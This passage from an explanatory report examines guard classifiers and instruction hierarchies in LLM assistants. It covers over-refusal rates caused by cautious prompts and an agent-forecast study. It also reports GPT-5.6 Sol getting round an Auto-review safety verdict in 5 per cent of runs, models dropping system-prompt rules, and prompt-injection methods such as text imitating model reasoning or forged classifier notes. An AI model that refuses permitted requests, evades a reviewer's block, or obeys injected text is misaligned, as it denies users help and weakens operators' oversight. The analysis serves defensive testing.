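With a hard gate, the 487 false alarms become 487 refusals. With soft gating, the language model receives a wrong warning but can still answer, so the harm depends on how much more cautious the warning makes it. Of the two prompts compared earlier, the permissive one led to refusals of 4.1 per cent of safe requests and the cautious one to refusals of 6.9 per cent. At those rates, 487 false alarms would cause about 14 additional refusals.

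A stronger prompt causes more refusals of harmless messages. *PsychoSafe* (2026) tested a system prompt for psychologically informed refusals on XSTest, a collection of harmless messages that look harmful and harmful ones with similar wording. The prompt raised refusals of the harmful messages from 59.0 to 78.5 per cent, but also raised full or partial refusals of the harmless ones from 13.2 to 24.0 per cent. In signal detection terms, *d*′ (how well the model separates harmful from harmless messages) rose only from about 1.34 to 1.50, while the criterion (lower means readier to refuse) fell from 0.44 to −0.04. Most of the change was therefore a greater readiness to refuse. If 487 false alarms each triggered this prompt, they would cause about 53 additional full or partial refusals. A version of the model trained to give such refusals refused only 3.6 to 9.2 per cent of the harmless messages,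 depending on the system prompt.

Both estimates come from system prompts that stayed the same for every message. A note that a particular message is harmful is more specific, so the model may give it more weight.

A guarded answer can also ask for clarification instead of refusing. In the experiment by Gupta and Tanwisuth, 47.4 per cent of responses asked for clarification when the prompt put clarification first, compared with 32.3 per cent under all other prompts. Prompts that put refusal first raised refusals from 15.5 to 20.8 per cent. The automated labels were imperfect, but the pattern is useful to an operator who expects many false alarms. She can tell the model to ask what the user needs, which delays an innocent user by a few seconds instead of denying them the answer.

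Soft gating works best when the message itself shows that the label is wrong. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of someone asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A classifier may react to "kill", but a language model can use the rest of the question to determine that no animal is in danger. The model also needs permission to act on that interpretation. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) describes a guard model that can allow a request, add a warning, ask for more context or refuse. The warning includes instructions to give a helpful but bounded answer and not to invent risks that the input doesn't support. The second instruction lets the language model discount a false alarm without disobeying the operator.

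The model can't do this when the message contains nothing to check the label against, as with the nurse who asks about a large dose. It may also react to a warning without examining it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. A second model forecast whether an agent's next action would break a safety rule.

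In one version, the agent could ask for a forecast and was free to ignore it, much as in soft gating. Four agents asked for forecasts in 25 to 47 per cent of office-type tasks. They then changed their action 88 to 95 per cent of the time, but the change improved safety in at most 20 per cent of the cases counted. Their overall safety scores were between 3.4 points lower and 2.6 points higher than without forecasts.

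In another version, a gate could block an action and send the agent the forecast as feedback. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the feedback with irrelevant text or reversed its meaning. The results for Qwen3.5-27B, on scales from 0 to 100, were:

| Forecast | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |

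Because of the gate, these results don't isolate the effect of the words, and blocked actions probably account for much of the collapse in the last row. But safety still improved when the feedback had nothing to do with the action, so a better safety score is poor evidence that an agent has understood its warnings. An operator who measured only safety would choose the reversed forecasts, so she also needs to count how many harmless messages still get a useful answer.

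### What a miss leaves behind

When the classifier misses a harmful message, the model relies on its standing instructions and the caution it learned in training. In the example, GuardAdvisor misses 14 of the 100 harmful messages, and the model answers these with the permissive prompt. It refuses 73.6 per cent of unsafe requests with that prompt, so it refuses about 10 of the 14 and fails to refuse about 4. The other 86 messages are flagged and get the cautious prompt. The model refuses 81.1 per cent of them and fails to refuse about 16.

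Four fifths of these failures therefore involve messages that the classifier caught. A classifier with no misses would reduce the total only from 20 to 19. Misses account for a larger share of the failures if the two models tend to get the same requests wrong.

A miss can also do active harm if the software reports that there is no problem. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that received a forecast of zero risk and went ahead without checking further. This recorded example doesn't show how often that happens, but it supports the earlier advice to leave negative results out of the prompt.

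The health assistant's operator can limit the damage by keeping a short version of any essential rule in the standing instructions. If the classifier misses a dose question, the model still has the instruction never to give a maximum dose from memory. The triggered rule can add the details. Users can also evade guard models deliberately, so miss rates measured on ordinary messages don't apply to those who try.

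### When the policy changes

A classifier can also start making mistakes because the operator has changed what counts as a mistake. For example, Qwen3Guard's F1 fell between the strict and loose policies of Ding and colleagues, as mentioned earlier. They report a relative fall of 19.2 per cent, or 16 points out of 83.

Part of that fall comes from the test, because half of the messages violate the strict policy but only a quarter violate the loose one, and F1 falls when violations become rarer. A classifier that caught 85 per cent of violations and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of permitted messages under both policies would score 82.9 under the strict policy and 69.4 under the loose one, close to Qwen3Guard's 83.0 and 67.1. Llama Guard 3 scored 66.7 under the strict policy, the same score as a program that flags every message.

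The comparison with FlexGuard is more informative because both models faced the same messages.

| | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |

FlexGuard's graded score makes almost no difference under the strict policy but adds 11 points under the loose one. On five public benchmarks with fixed definitions of harm, FlexGuard and Qwen3Guard's loose setting both averaged about 84. The graded score therefore seems to help mainly when an operator's policy differs from the one that shaped the guard model's training data.

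A severity score could make false alarms milder. An operator could add a request for care to the system prompt at a score of 50 and a firm rule at 80, so that a slightly overrated message would get only the request. Ding and colleagues didn't test this. Severity is a matter of judgement, since the language model that supplied FlexGuard's training scores agreed with human annotators on only 72 per cent of user messages. All of this work was in English.

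### Longer, foreign and unfamiliar messages

Guard models learn mostly from short texts. Chen and colleagues hid safe and unsafe texts in harmless Wikipedia passages and tested 15 guard models and settings on the results. As the total length grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of unsafe texts they recognised fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while the share of safe texts they recognised fell by only 1.3. WildGuard recognised 86 per cent of unsafe texts at the shortest length and almost none at the longest. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell from 84 to 69 per cent.

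The main cause was dilution. The average fell from 76 to 25 per cent when the researchers filled the space with harmless Wikipedia text, but only from 85 to 68 per cent when they filled it with copies of the unsafe text. In the six models they examined more closely, the share of attention on the unsafe text fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level.

An operator who gives the classifier the whole conversation risks the same problem, though a conversation differs from a set of encyclopaedia articles. She can split the text into pieces and flag all of it if the classifier marks any piece unsafe. When Chen and colleagues tested splitting, it improved the average performance of six models across five benchmarks by 22 per cent. However, each piece adds another chance of a false alarm. If the false alarm rate is 1 per cent per piece and errors are independent, splitting a harmless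 conversation into 20 pieces produces at least one false alarm 18 per cent of the time. She can instead score the newest message twice, once alone and once with the last few turns, which leaves only two chances of error.

A classifier can also fail to return a readable label when the input is very long. At the greatest length in this test, the software couldn't read about 40 per cent of WildGuard's outputs. The operator's code has to treat such an output as a flag, a pass or a reason to try again.

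Language matters less in the available figures, at least for larger models. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) measured how often a change of language flipped a guard model's verdict. For six small models, the average increase over a placebo comparison was 0.8 percentage points in French, 1.3 in German, 2.5 in Turkish, 2.8 in Swahili and 3.2 in Amharic. Two larger models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B, showed no change. Some flips were new false alarms, which rose significantly in seven guard models in Turkish and five in German. When harmful messages are rare, three more percentage points of false alarms would reduce GuardAdvisor's share of correct warnings from 15 to 10 per cent. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, also found that guard models scored highest in English, and warns that English tests overstate how well they work in other languages.

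A classifier may work almost as well on new subject matter as on the material it was trained on, or it may fail badly. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) trained a guard model to check web agents' behaviour against written policies. The model was about 93 per cent accurate in its training domains and 90.8 per cent accurate in new ones. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3 on social bias, which is broader than the hateful and toxic content it usually detects. Its F1 was 16.8 on one collection and 0 on another, while the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B scored 73.7 and 91.5. One plausible explanation is that a classifier can handle new settings if its task stays the same, but not a category it never learned.

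Classifiers are also worse at choosing the right category than at detecting harm. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) tested several guard systems on messages from new sources, and the accuracy of their category labels fell most. An operator who uses the label to pick a rule should therefore test whether the right rule appears, since a message correctly classified as harmful can still trigger the wrong instruction.

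A second classifier can catch some of these errors. *CorrectGuard* (2026) estimates whether a guard model's verdict is right. On unseen datasets, methods that learn from examples in the prompt were 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate than trusting every verdict. The gain generally shrank as the guard model improved. The operator could use this estimate to withhold doubtful warnings, though she would need to test it on her own traffic too.

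### Uneven errors between users

Average error rates can hide large differences between groups. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guard models on web sentences that mention people's gender or origin. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1 per cent of sentences about transgender people and 21.5 per cent of sentences about cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3 and 43.6 per cent respectively.

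These flag rates are not false alarm rates, because the comparison used only sentences that at least one filter for training data had already flagged, and the content of those sentences differed between groups. For example, Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9 per cent of sentences about Central Americans, but 99.3 per cent of those sentences matched a list of sexual words, so sexual content may explain the flags more than nationality does. In a separate sample, two annotators would have kept 91.3 per cent of the text that guard models flagged, but they were deciding whether to remove a document, not how an assistant should answer a message.

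*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) compared sentences that were identical except for the group named. The gaps between groups in false alarms largely disappeared, but the gaps in misses remained. Before this control, one model, GLM, had wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6 per cent of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people were on reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. This is good evidence that the group's name wasn't the main trigger for the false alarms, but people who use reclaimed slurs about themselves still get them.

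How a classifier scores mentions of a group is also only a rough guide to how it treats the group's members. Evidence about how it handles the way people write is closer to what an operator needs. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) reports that toxicity detectors gave higher scores to features of African American English, which led to more suppression of Black authors. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports the same pattern in harmful-content detection, even when the text doesn't mention race. Similarly, a topic classifier that learned dose questions from standard English may miss the same question in dialect, and the user won't get the rule about the pharmacist.

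Such errors fall repeatedly on the same people. A false alarm rate of 5 per cent could mean that the classifier wrongly flags one in 20 of every user's messages, or that it wrongly flags half the messages from a tenth of users. In the second case, the assistant is guarded with those users much of the time. Few of them are likely to complain, because soft gating can be as invisible to them as Fable 5's hidden safeguard was.

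The operator therefore has to look for the difference by measuring *H* and *F* separately for each language and, where the law allows, for different ways of writing. This takes more labelled messages than an overall check. With 200 harmless messages from a group and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the margin of error is about plus or minus three percentage points, so she could miss a rate 1.5 times the average.

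## Whether system instructions hold against conflicting user messages

To test whether a system instruction holds, a researcher must pair it with a user instruction that the model can't follow at the same time. The system prompt might require at least ten sentences while the user asks for fewer than five, and a program counts the sentences to see which instruction the model followed. An operator can test the pharmacist rule the same way, by having a user ask the assistant to leave out the referral and checking whether the reply still includes it.

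Some failures in such a test have nothing to do with the conflict, because models sometimes drop instructions that nobody has contradicted. Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, therefore use two conditions. The model receives only the higher-ranking instruction in the reference condition, and also receives a contradictory lower-ranking one in the conflict condition. If the health assistant includes the referral in 97 per cent of replies in the first condition and 85 per cent in the second, the contradiction accounts for the 12-percentage-point drop. Their benchmark also varies the language of each instruction, which matters to an operator who writes her rules in English and has users who write in Polish.

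Whether the rule holds also depends on how the user pushes back. A plain conflict is a single request that contradicts the rule, such as asking for the number of tablets without the advice about pharmacists. In a persistent argument, the user argues against the rule over several messages, giving reasons that may be true. A crafted input is a message written to make the model ignore higher-ranked instructions, often by someone who has already tried other versions. A model that follows the rule in nearly every plain conflict may still abandon it in a long argument, so the operator needs to know which kind of pushback a published score measures.

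### Formatting conflicts in models from 2024

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested six models on simple conflicts about language, capital letters, length, number of sentences and keywords. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory constraints and wrote two versions of each combination, one with each constraint in the system prompt, for a total of 1,200 prompts. They also wrote a longer, more detailed version of each prompt. The table shows the percentage of responses to the short prompts that met the system prompt's constraint.

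| Model | No conflict | Conflicting user message | Conflict, with emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 |

The emphasis was an instruction in the system prompt to always follow the constraint. Across all prompt versions with a conflict, the average rates ranged from 9.6 per cent for Qwen to 45.8 per cent for GPT-4o mini.

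Some of the remaining responses met neither constraint. Geng and colleagues counted a response this way if it mixed capitals with lower case, or if it was written in French with an English translation added. GPT-4o mentioned the conflict in 12 per cent of its responses. Of these, fewer than 1 per cent followed only the user's constraint, and about half met neither.

The models' default tendencies also affected the results. When both constraints were in the user's message, all six models more often wrote in lower case than in capitals, and more often wrote ten or more sentences than fewer than five. A system prompt will seem more effective than it is if it calls for something the model would do anyway. This is a problem for the pharmacist rule because many models mention a pharmacist without being told to. The operator can check for this by running the same test without the rule and comparing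 the results.

A model might also treat length and capitalization as the user's to decide, especially when the system prompt gives no reason for its constraint. Under OpenAI's published order of authority, doing so is still a mistake, but dropping a medical referral would be a more serious one.

### Claims of authority

Geng and colleagues also tested whether models respond to social authority. They put both constraints in a single user message and attributed one to a chief executive and the other to an intern. In other versions, they attributed the constraints to a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or to a large majority of experts and a minority. The table shows how often three models followed only the constraint from the more authoritative source, alongside the same models' results with the system prompt.

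| Model | System prompt | Chief executive | *Nature* paper | Expert majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.1 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 47.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 61.5 |

Geng and colleagues conclude that models defer more reliably to familiar kinds of authority than to the system role. This is surprising, and the table supports it less well than it seems to.

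Each constraint had the stronger backing equally often, so a model that ignored the backing would follow the favoured constraint in half of the responses that met exactly one. If it met exactly one in 70 per cent of responses, it would score 35 per cent, about the same as Qwen's score with the chief executive as the authority. Such a model could score at most 50 per cent. GPT-4o mini exceeded that with all three kinds of authority, but Claude did so only with the expert majority, and its score there varied from 75.6 per cent with the constraints in one order to 30.8 per cent in the other.

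The experiment also never tested a user message that cited a chief executive against a conflicting rule in the system prompt. It gives fairly good evidence that an appeal to expert opinion can sway some models, but only weak evidence that such an appeal overrides a system prompt. Operators should still include claims of authority in their own tests, since users of a health assistant are quite likely to write that they are nurses or that their doctor approved the dose.

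### IH-Benchmark

IHEval, a 2025 benchmark, covers conflicts involving conversation history and tool outputs as well as system prompts and user messages. Its conflicts are fairly simple. The ones reused in *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of language models as judges, have at most two turns and three constraints. Most judges still did worse on them than random guessing, apparently because they picked responses that followed the user and broke the system prompt. If an operator asks a language model which of two replies is better, it may well pick the one that ignored her rule. Searching the reply for the word "pharmacist" is a safer first check for the referral.

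The most detailed results come from *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026). The researchers, who work at the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 language model configurations, with five runs each. In 499 of the scenarios, a user asks for something the system prompt rules out, and in 1,824, a tool's output contains an instruction the user never gave. Programs checked the responses, with help from a language model when a check depended on meaning. That model used detailed criteria and agreed with human labels on all 300 responses in a sample.

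On average, the models followed the system prompt's rule in 84.6 per cent of the first group of scenarios. They resisted instructions in tool outputs only 69.6 per cent of the time. Rates of following the system prompt ranged from 56.4 per cent for GLM 4.7 Flash to 98.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 with low reasoning effort, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 97.5 per cent. When the user's request was compatible with the rule, the models passed 96.6 per cent of the tests, so ordinary lapses explain only a small part of the failures.

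These rates are much higher than those of Geng and colleagues, but much of the difference must come from the tests rather than from models becoming more obedient within a year. GPT-4o is in both studies, and it averaged 40.8 per cent in the earlier one and 85.7 per cent in the later one. In IH-Benchmark, a refusal passes if the rule is a prohibition, whereas in the earlier study a model had to complete the writing task and fully meet the system prompt's constraint. Many of McCauley and colleagues' system prompts also tell the model to ignore attempts to override the rule.

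Newer models still do much better on the same test. GPT-4o broke the system prompt's rule in 14.3 per cent of the scenarios, and GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning broke it in 1.7 per cent.

McCauley and colleagues tested four models with and without reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. The table shows how often the models followed the system prompt's rule.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
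|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0 | 98.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.3 | 95.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 84.4 | 91.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.7 | 92.7 |

All four did better with reasoning, though the two versions of Grok may differ in other ways. Operators often turn reasoning off in chat products to save time and money. Those who do should rerun their tests, because a rule that held with reasoning may hold less often without it.

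### Which rules gave way

Models kept some kinds of system rule much more reliably than others. These are the averages for all 32 configurations:

| What the system prompt restricts | Rule held |
|---|---|
| Topics and opinions | 93.8% |
| How the model may use a permitted tool | 91.5% |
| Language, wording and format | 84.5% |
| Accuracy and completeness | 84.5% |
| Disclosure of information | 82.0% |
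| Which tools the model may call | 71.0% |

The low figure for tools comes largely from rules that forbid every tool call, which held in only 53.2 per cent of scenarios. Rules against one particular tool held in 89.5 per cent.

The health assistant's rules belong to different rows of this table. The rule to discuss only health matters restricts topics, and the models followed the closest equivalent in 97.1 per cent of scenarios. The medication rule requires the answer to contain certain things. In the closest test, the system prompt forbids the model to leave required details out of a record, and the user asks it to do so. The models followed that rule in only 68.7 per cent of scenarios. An assistant may therefore reliably refuse requests for poetry and still drop the leaflet's warnings when a user asks for a shorter answer.

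The best models did very well on both kinds of rule. GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning scored 98.8 per cent on accuracy and completeness, while GPT-4o scored 75.8 per cent. The choice of model therefore matters more for rules about required content than one would expect from the averages.

Many failures were partial. In the tests on forbidden topics, the judge found a partial answer in 5.4 per cent of cases and a full one in 3.7 per cent. The operator may want to count partial and full failures separately, since a reply that gives the leaflet's figure but omits the referral is better than one that invents a figure.

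The wording of the system prompt had a large effect. With the rule stated plainly, the models kept it in 78.3 per cent of scenarios where the user directly asked them to break it. This rose to 93.2 per cent when the system prompt also contained clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. A third version also required a scripted refusal, and the rate fell to 85.0 per cent. DeepSeek V3.1's rate fell from 88.6 to 41.1 per cent. A model could fail this version just by refusing in its own words, so the drop doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often. But the drop is a good reason not to require an exact sentence about pharmacists if any clear referral would do.

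The models scored slightly lower on indirect requests than on direct ones, averaging 83.1 and 85.8 per cent. In a direct request, the user tells the health assistant to leave out the referral. In an indirect one, she might ask for a reply that consists of a single number, which excludes the referral without mentioning the rule. Grok 4.20 with reasoning dropped from 96.3 per cent on direct requests to 86.3 on indirect ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed. An operator who tests only direct requests will probably overestimate how reliably the model follows her rules.

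Each of these scenarios had a single user turn with fixed wording, and nearly all the requests were harmless in themselves. The scores therefore apply to simple conflicts between system and user instructions, and the models tested predate GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Crafted attacks and developers' own figures

The most recent figures for crafted input come from OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes an automated attacker that sends a message, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI trained the attacker against a collection of defending models, rewarding it for each success. In one set of scenarios with attacks hidden in outside content, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for human attackers.

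OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed against 0.05 per cent of the direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the system or developer instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Sol's successor had a success rate of 99.99 per cent against such attacks.

OpenAI measured both figures itself. It tested Sol in scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on, but the attacker was still GPT-Red, whose attacks Sol had learned to resist. Astra's training continued the same approach. The card calls the test automated but doesn't specify whether GPT-Red adapted its attacks to Astra's responses. The figures show that the training worked very well against GPT-Red, but a different attacker might find weaknesses it missed.

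A success rate per attempt also understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 0.05 per cent chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. At 0.01 per cent per attempt, it is about 1 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, because the attacker learns from each reply.

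Instructions hidden in web pages, documents and other content can be much more likely to succeed when an attacker tries repeatedly. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of such attacks. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5 per cent of scenarios, compared with 27.0 per cent for Sol. If each attempt succeeded 0.21 per cent of the time, as in OpenAI's tests, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be only about 3 per cent. The two results don't contradict each other, because the attacks were different, but they show that a near-perfect average on one collection of attacks doesn't guarantee similar results on another.

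These attacks came through outside content, which is harder to resist than a user's own message. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern for GPT-5.6, which had few failures against direct attacks and more when the attack came through tools.

### Long conversations

OpenAI's tests with simulated users come closer to the situation where a user disagrees with the assistant and continues to argue, though they measure compliance with OpenAI's own policies, not with an operator's system prompt. In the August update to OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), the simulated users adapt to the model's replies over an extended conversation, and the metric is the share of the model's messages that comply with the policy. The table compares these results with those from OpenAI's standard tests, which score only the final response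 in a fixed dialogue.

| Self-harm test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Final response in a fixed dialogue | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| All responses to a simulated user | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The standard test shows practically no difference between the models, but longer conversations show a significant decline. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in its experiments with real users and was still investigating the discrepancy. All the conversations were deliberately difficult, but a test of final responses can still miss a problem that appears when the user adapts.

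A per-message compliance rate can also make whole conversations look more compliant than they are. In the mental health test, 98.1 per cent of Sol's messages complied. If violations were independent, only about 83 per cent of conversations with ten replies would be free of them (0.981¹⁰). Violations probably cluster, which would leave more conversations free of them but put more in each of the rest. For the medication rule, the operator should therefore count the conversations in which the assistant broke the rule at least once, as well as the individual replies that broke it.

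OpenAI also tests its models against attackers that probe and adjust over several turns to obtain harmful assistance. For Astra, it used attackers held out of training and counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a given number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models. This is more convincing evidence of robustness than the score against GPT-Red, because the attackers were adaptive and unfamiliar. But models are strongly trained not to help with violence or cyberattacks, whatever the operator has written, and are not comparably trained to keep a harmless rule about leaflets for 30 messages.

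McCauley and colleagues left long conversations for a separate study because the correct behaviour becomes harder to define as the user's goals change and legitimate instructions may replace earlier ones. In the health assistant, the rule can also switch off between messages when the classifier's score falls. If the referral disappears after eight messages, a tester has to check which rules were active for each message before attributing the loss to the language model.

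### Text that imitates the operator

Some crafted inputs imitate the parts of the prompt that a user isn't supposed to write. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Their success rate against Sol could still be many times Sol's average of 0.05 per cent, so an operator who cares about imitation should test it separately and not rely on an overall score.

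IH-Benchmark contains a related test in which the text comes from a tool, not a user. McCauley and colleagues added formatting that made an instruction appear to be outside the tool's output. Average compliance with the user's actual task fell from 75.4 to 69.6 per cent. A detailed warning in the system prompt reduced the effect of the formatting but didn't eliminate it. The effect also varied by model. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack with or without the formatting, and Grok 4.20 with reasoning did better with the formatting than without it.

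These results matter most when the classifier's note isn't in the system prompt. If the software places the note beside the newest message, a user can write one that looks the same. Anthropic's rule that a genuine reminder never loosens Claude's restrictions helps only against imitations that openly loosen them. A false note saying the message is about appointments would switch off the medication rule without appearing to loosen anything.

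McCauley and colleagues distinguish authority delegated by the system prompt from authority that a text merely claims. If the system prompt tells the model to follow the decision of an authenticated permission checker, the checker's output has delegated authority, while a document that merely claims to contain an official decision has none. A classifier's note in a tool message can have delegated authority in the same way, provided that users and outside documents can't write to that channel. McCauley and colleagues' benchmark covers only text without delegated authority, so it doesn't measure how well models tell the two apart.

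### Tests closer to a classifier's note

None of these conflict tests put a classifier's label in the system prompt and then had a user dispute it, so the case that classifier-triggered rules will hold rests mainly on evidence about system prompts in general. That evidence applies reasonably well to a finished instruction, since the model receives the same text whether a classifier or a person chose it. It applies less well to a label with a probability, because the probability shows that the label could be wrong and gives the user a reason to dispute it.

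OpenAI's card for Astra describes a test of whether a model tries to get around another model's verdict. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a model called Auto-review checks certain commands. When it judges a command unsafe, it blocks the command and sends the working model a message with the verdict and an instruction to avoid similar actions. In tests that began just after such a message, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the verdict in 5 per cent of runs at maximum reasoning effort, mostly by retrying something similar, while Astra never did. OpenAI built the test after it finished training Astra.

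This shows a model can take another model's judgement seriously, but no user told Astra the verdict was wrong. The verdict also came with a block, so Astra would have needed a workaround to ignore it.

OpenAI's Astra also applies stricter limits when it knows or the system predicts that a user is under 18, and OpenAI trained it to be able to refuse more readily with users flagged as potentially high-risk. Age prediction raises the same difficulty as the nurse's dose question, because adults mistaken for teenagers will say they are adults, and so will some teenagers. OpenAI reports its results for under-18 users by subject, such as eating disorders and gore, so the results don't show how the model responds to a user who disputes the prediction.

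### Correction or override

A user who objects to the medication rule may be right. For example, someone who asks how many tablets to dissolve in ten litres of water may mean fertiliser for her tomatoes. If she replies that nobody is going to swallow the tablets, the assistant should believe her and answer, because she has corrected the classifier's label and the operator never wanted the rule to apply to plant food.

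The instruction hierarchy ranks instructions, but a classifier output such as "this is a dose question" is a factual claim, even when it appears in the system prompt. The user often knows more than the classifier about whether it is true. When the user objects, a useful test is to assume the objection is true and check whether the rule still applies. If the tablets are for tomatoes, the rule's condition isn't met and there is no conflict to resolve. The rule still applies to a user who says she is a nurse, because her message is still a dose question.

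This reasoning works only if the rule specifies when it applies, as the wording suggested earlier does. If the instruction were unconditional, the model would have to either disobey the operator or refer a gardener to a pharmacist.

An objection is also evidence, and its weight depends on who tends to make it. Suppose that 30 per cent of users with a wrong label object to it, compared with 3 per cent of users with a correct one. An objection then divides the odds of a dose question by ten:

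new odds = old odds × (0.03 / 0.30).

A score of 0.82 corresponds to odds of 4.56, which fall to 0.456, or a probability of 0.31. That is still above the earlier example's threshold of 0.2, so the operator should keep the rule unless the message itself settles the matter. A score of 0.25 falls to about 0.03, so the operator should remove the rule. If the classifier's input also includes the objection, its new score already reflects it, and the operator shouldn't count it twice.

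The calculation stops working once users learn that objecting switches the rule off. People with correct labels then object as often as people with wrong ones, so the ratio rises to one and an objection is no longer evidence that the label is wrong. The model should therefore give more weight to details it can check against the conversation, such as the ten litres of water, than to a bare statement that the label is wrong.

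The assistant cannot check some of the claims users make, so the operator has to decide in advance how it should treat them and can put that decision in the system prompt. For example, the assistant could accept any plausible correction of the topic but apply the same dose rule to users who say they are professionals. This would barely inconvenience a real nurse, because she would still get the leaflet's figure, with one unnecessary sentence about a pharmacist. If the rule withheld the figure, it would inconvenience her much more, and the operator would have more reason to offer professionals another way to prove who they are.

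Conflict benchmarks don't reward a model for accepting corrections. In IH-Benchmark's conflict scenarios, the system prompt's rule always applies, and the control requests fit the rule, so a model that rejected every correction could get a perfect score. The instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule, which raised compliance so much, might encourage a model to reject corrections, since it could mistake them for override attempts.

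An operator can measure both kinds of mistake with two sets of messages. In one set the label is correct and the user tries to get rid of the rule. In the other the label is wrong and the user points this out. Suppose two models keep the rule at these rates:

| | Label correct, user objects | Label wrong, user objects | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 60% | 1.80 |
| Model B | 92% | 10% | 2.69 |

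A conflict benchmark would include only the first column and rank Model A higher. Model B is considerably better at telling a correction from an override, as measured by *d*′, the discriminability measure used earlier for refusals. However, its operator would have to accept that it drops the rule in 8 per cent of cases where it should keep it. That is probably worth accepting for a referral to a pharmacist, but it may not be for a rule that prevents serious harm, in which case the operator would need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the language model's judgement.

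## Where the hierarchy fails inside the model, and what strengthens it

A model may omit the referral to a pharmacist because it failed to keep track of the rule, because it put the user's wishes ahead of the rule, or because it planned the referral but didn't include it in the reply. The conflict tests described so far score only the reply, so they count all of these as the same failure. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, distinguish them by examining the model's written reasoning.

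### When a message counts as an instruction

Kariyappa and Suh give each message a privilege level, in essentially the same order that Wallace and colleagues use. Each message can have an instruction part, which covers what the model should do or avoid, and a data part, which the model only has to process.

Whether text is an instruction depends on the context. Suppose an email asks when a company will release its next model. The email is just data if the user wants a summary of her inbox. But if she wants the assistant to answer her emails, the question implies an instruction to reveal the date, which conflicts with a system prompt that forbids sharing project details with outsiders.

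The model should follow whatever remains after it removes every instruction that a higher-ranking one contradicts. If *I* is the set of all instructions in the context and ℓ(*i*) is the privilege level of instruction *i*, the active instructions are

*A* = *I* without {*i* : some *j* in *I* conflicts with *i*, and ℓ(*j*) > ℓ(*i*)}.

Under these definitions, a classifier's note such as "medication_dose, 0.82" is only data until the system prompt contains a rule for that label. With the rule, the note implies an instruction to refer the user to a pharmacist. The gardener's reply that the tablets are for her tomatoes is also data, and a model that mistakes it for a lower-ranking instruction will discard it.

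### Finding, ranking and carrying out

To follow the hierarchy, a model has to find the relevant instructions, work out which are active, and write a reply that follows the active ones. Kariyappa and Suh call failures at these steps identification, conflict resolution and response realization failures, and they assign each bad reply to the earliest step that went wrong.

One experiment used IHEval conflicts between a system prompt and a user message, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges inserted between the two. Each setting included 541 conflicts about formatting and 1,860 about safety, such as attempts to extract a protected phrase. A program checked the replies of Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a language model then examined the reasoning behind each failure.

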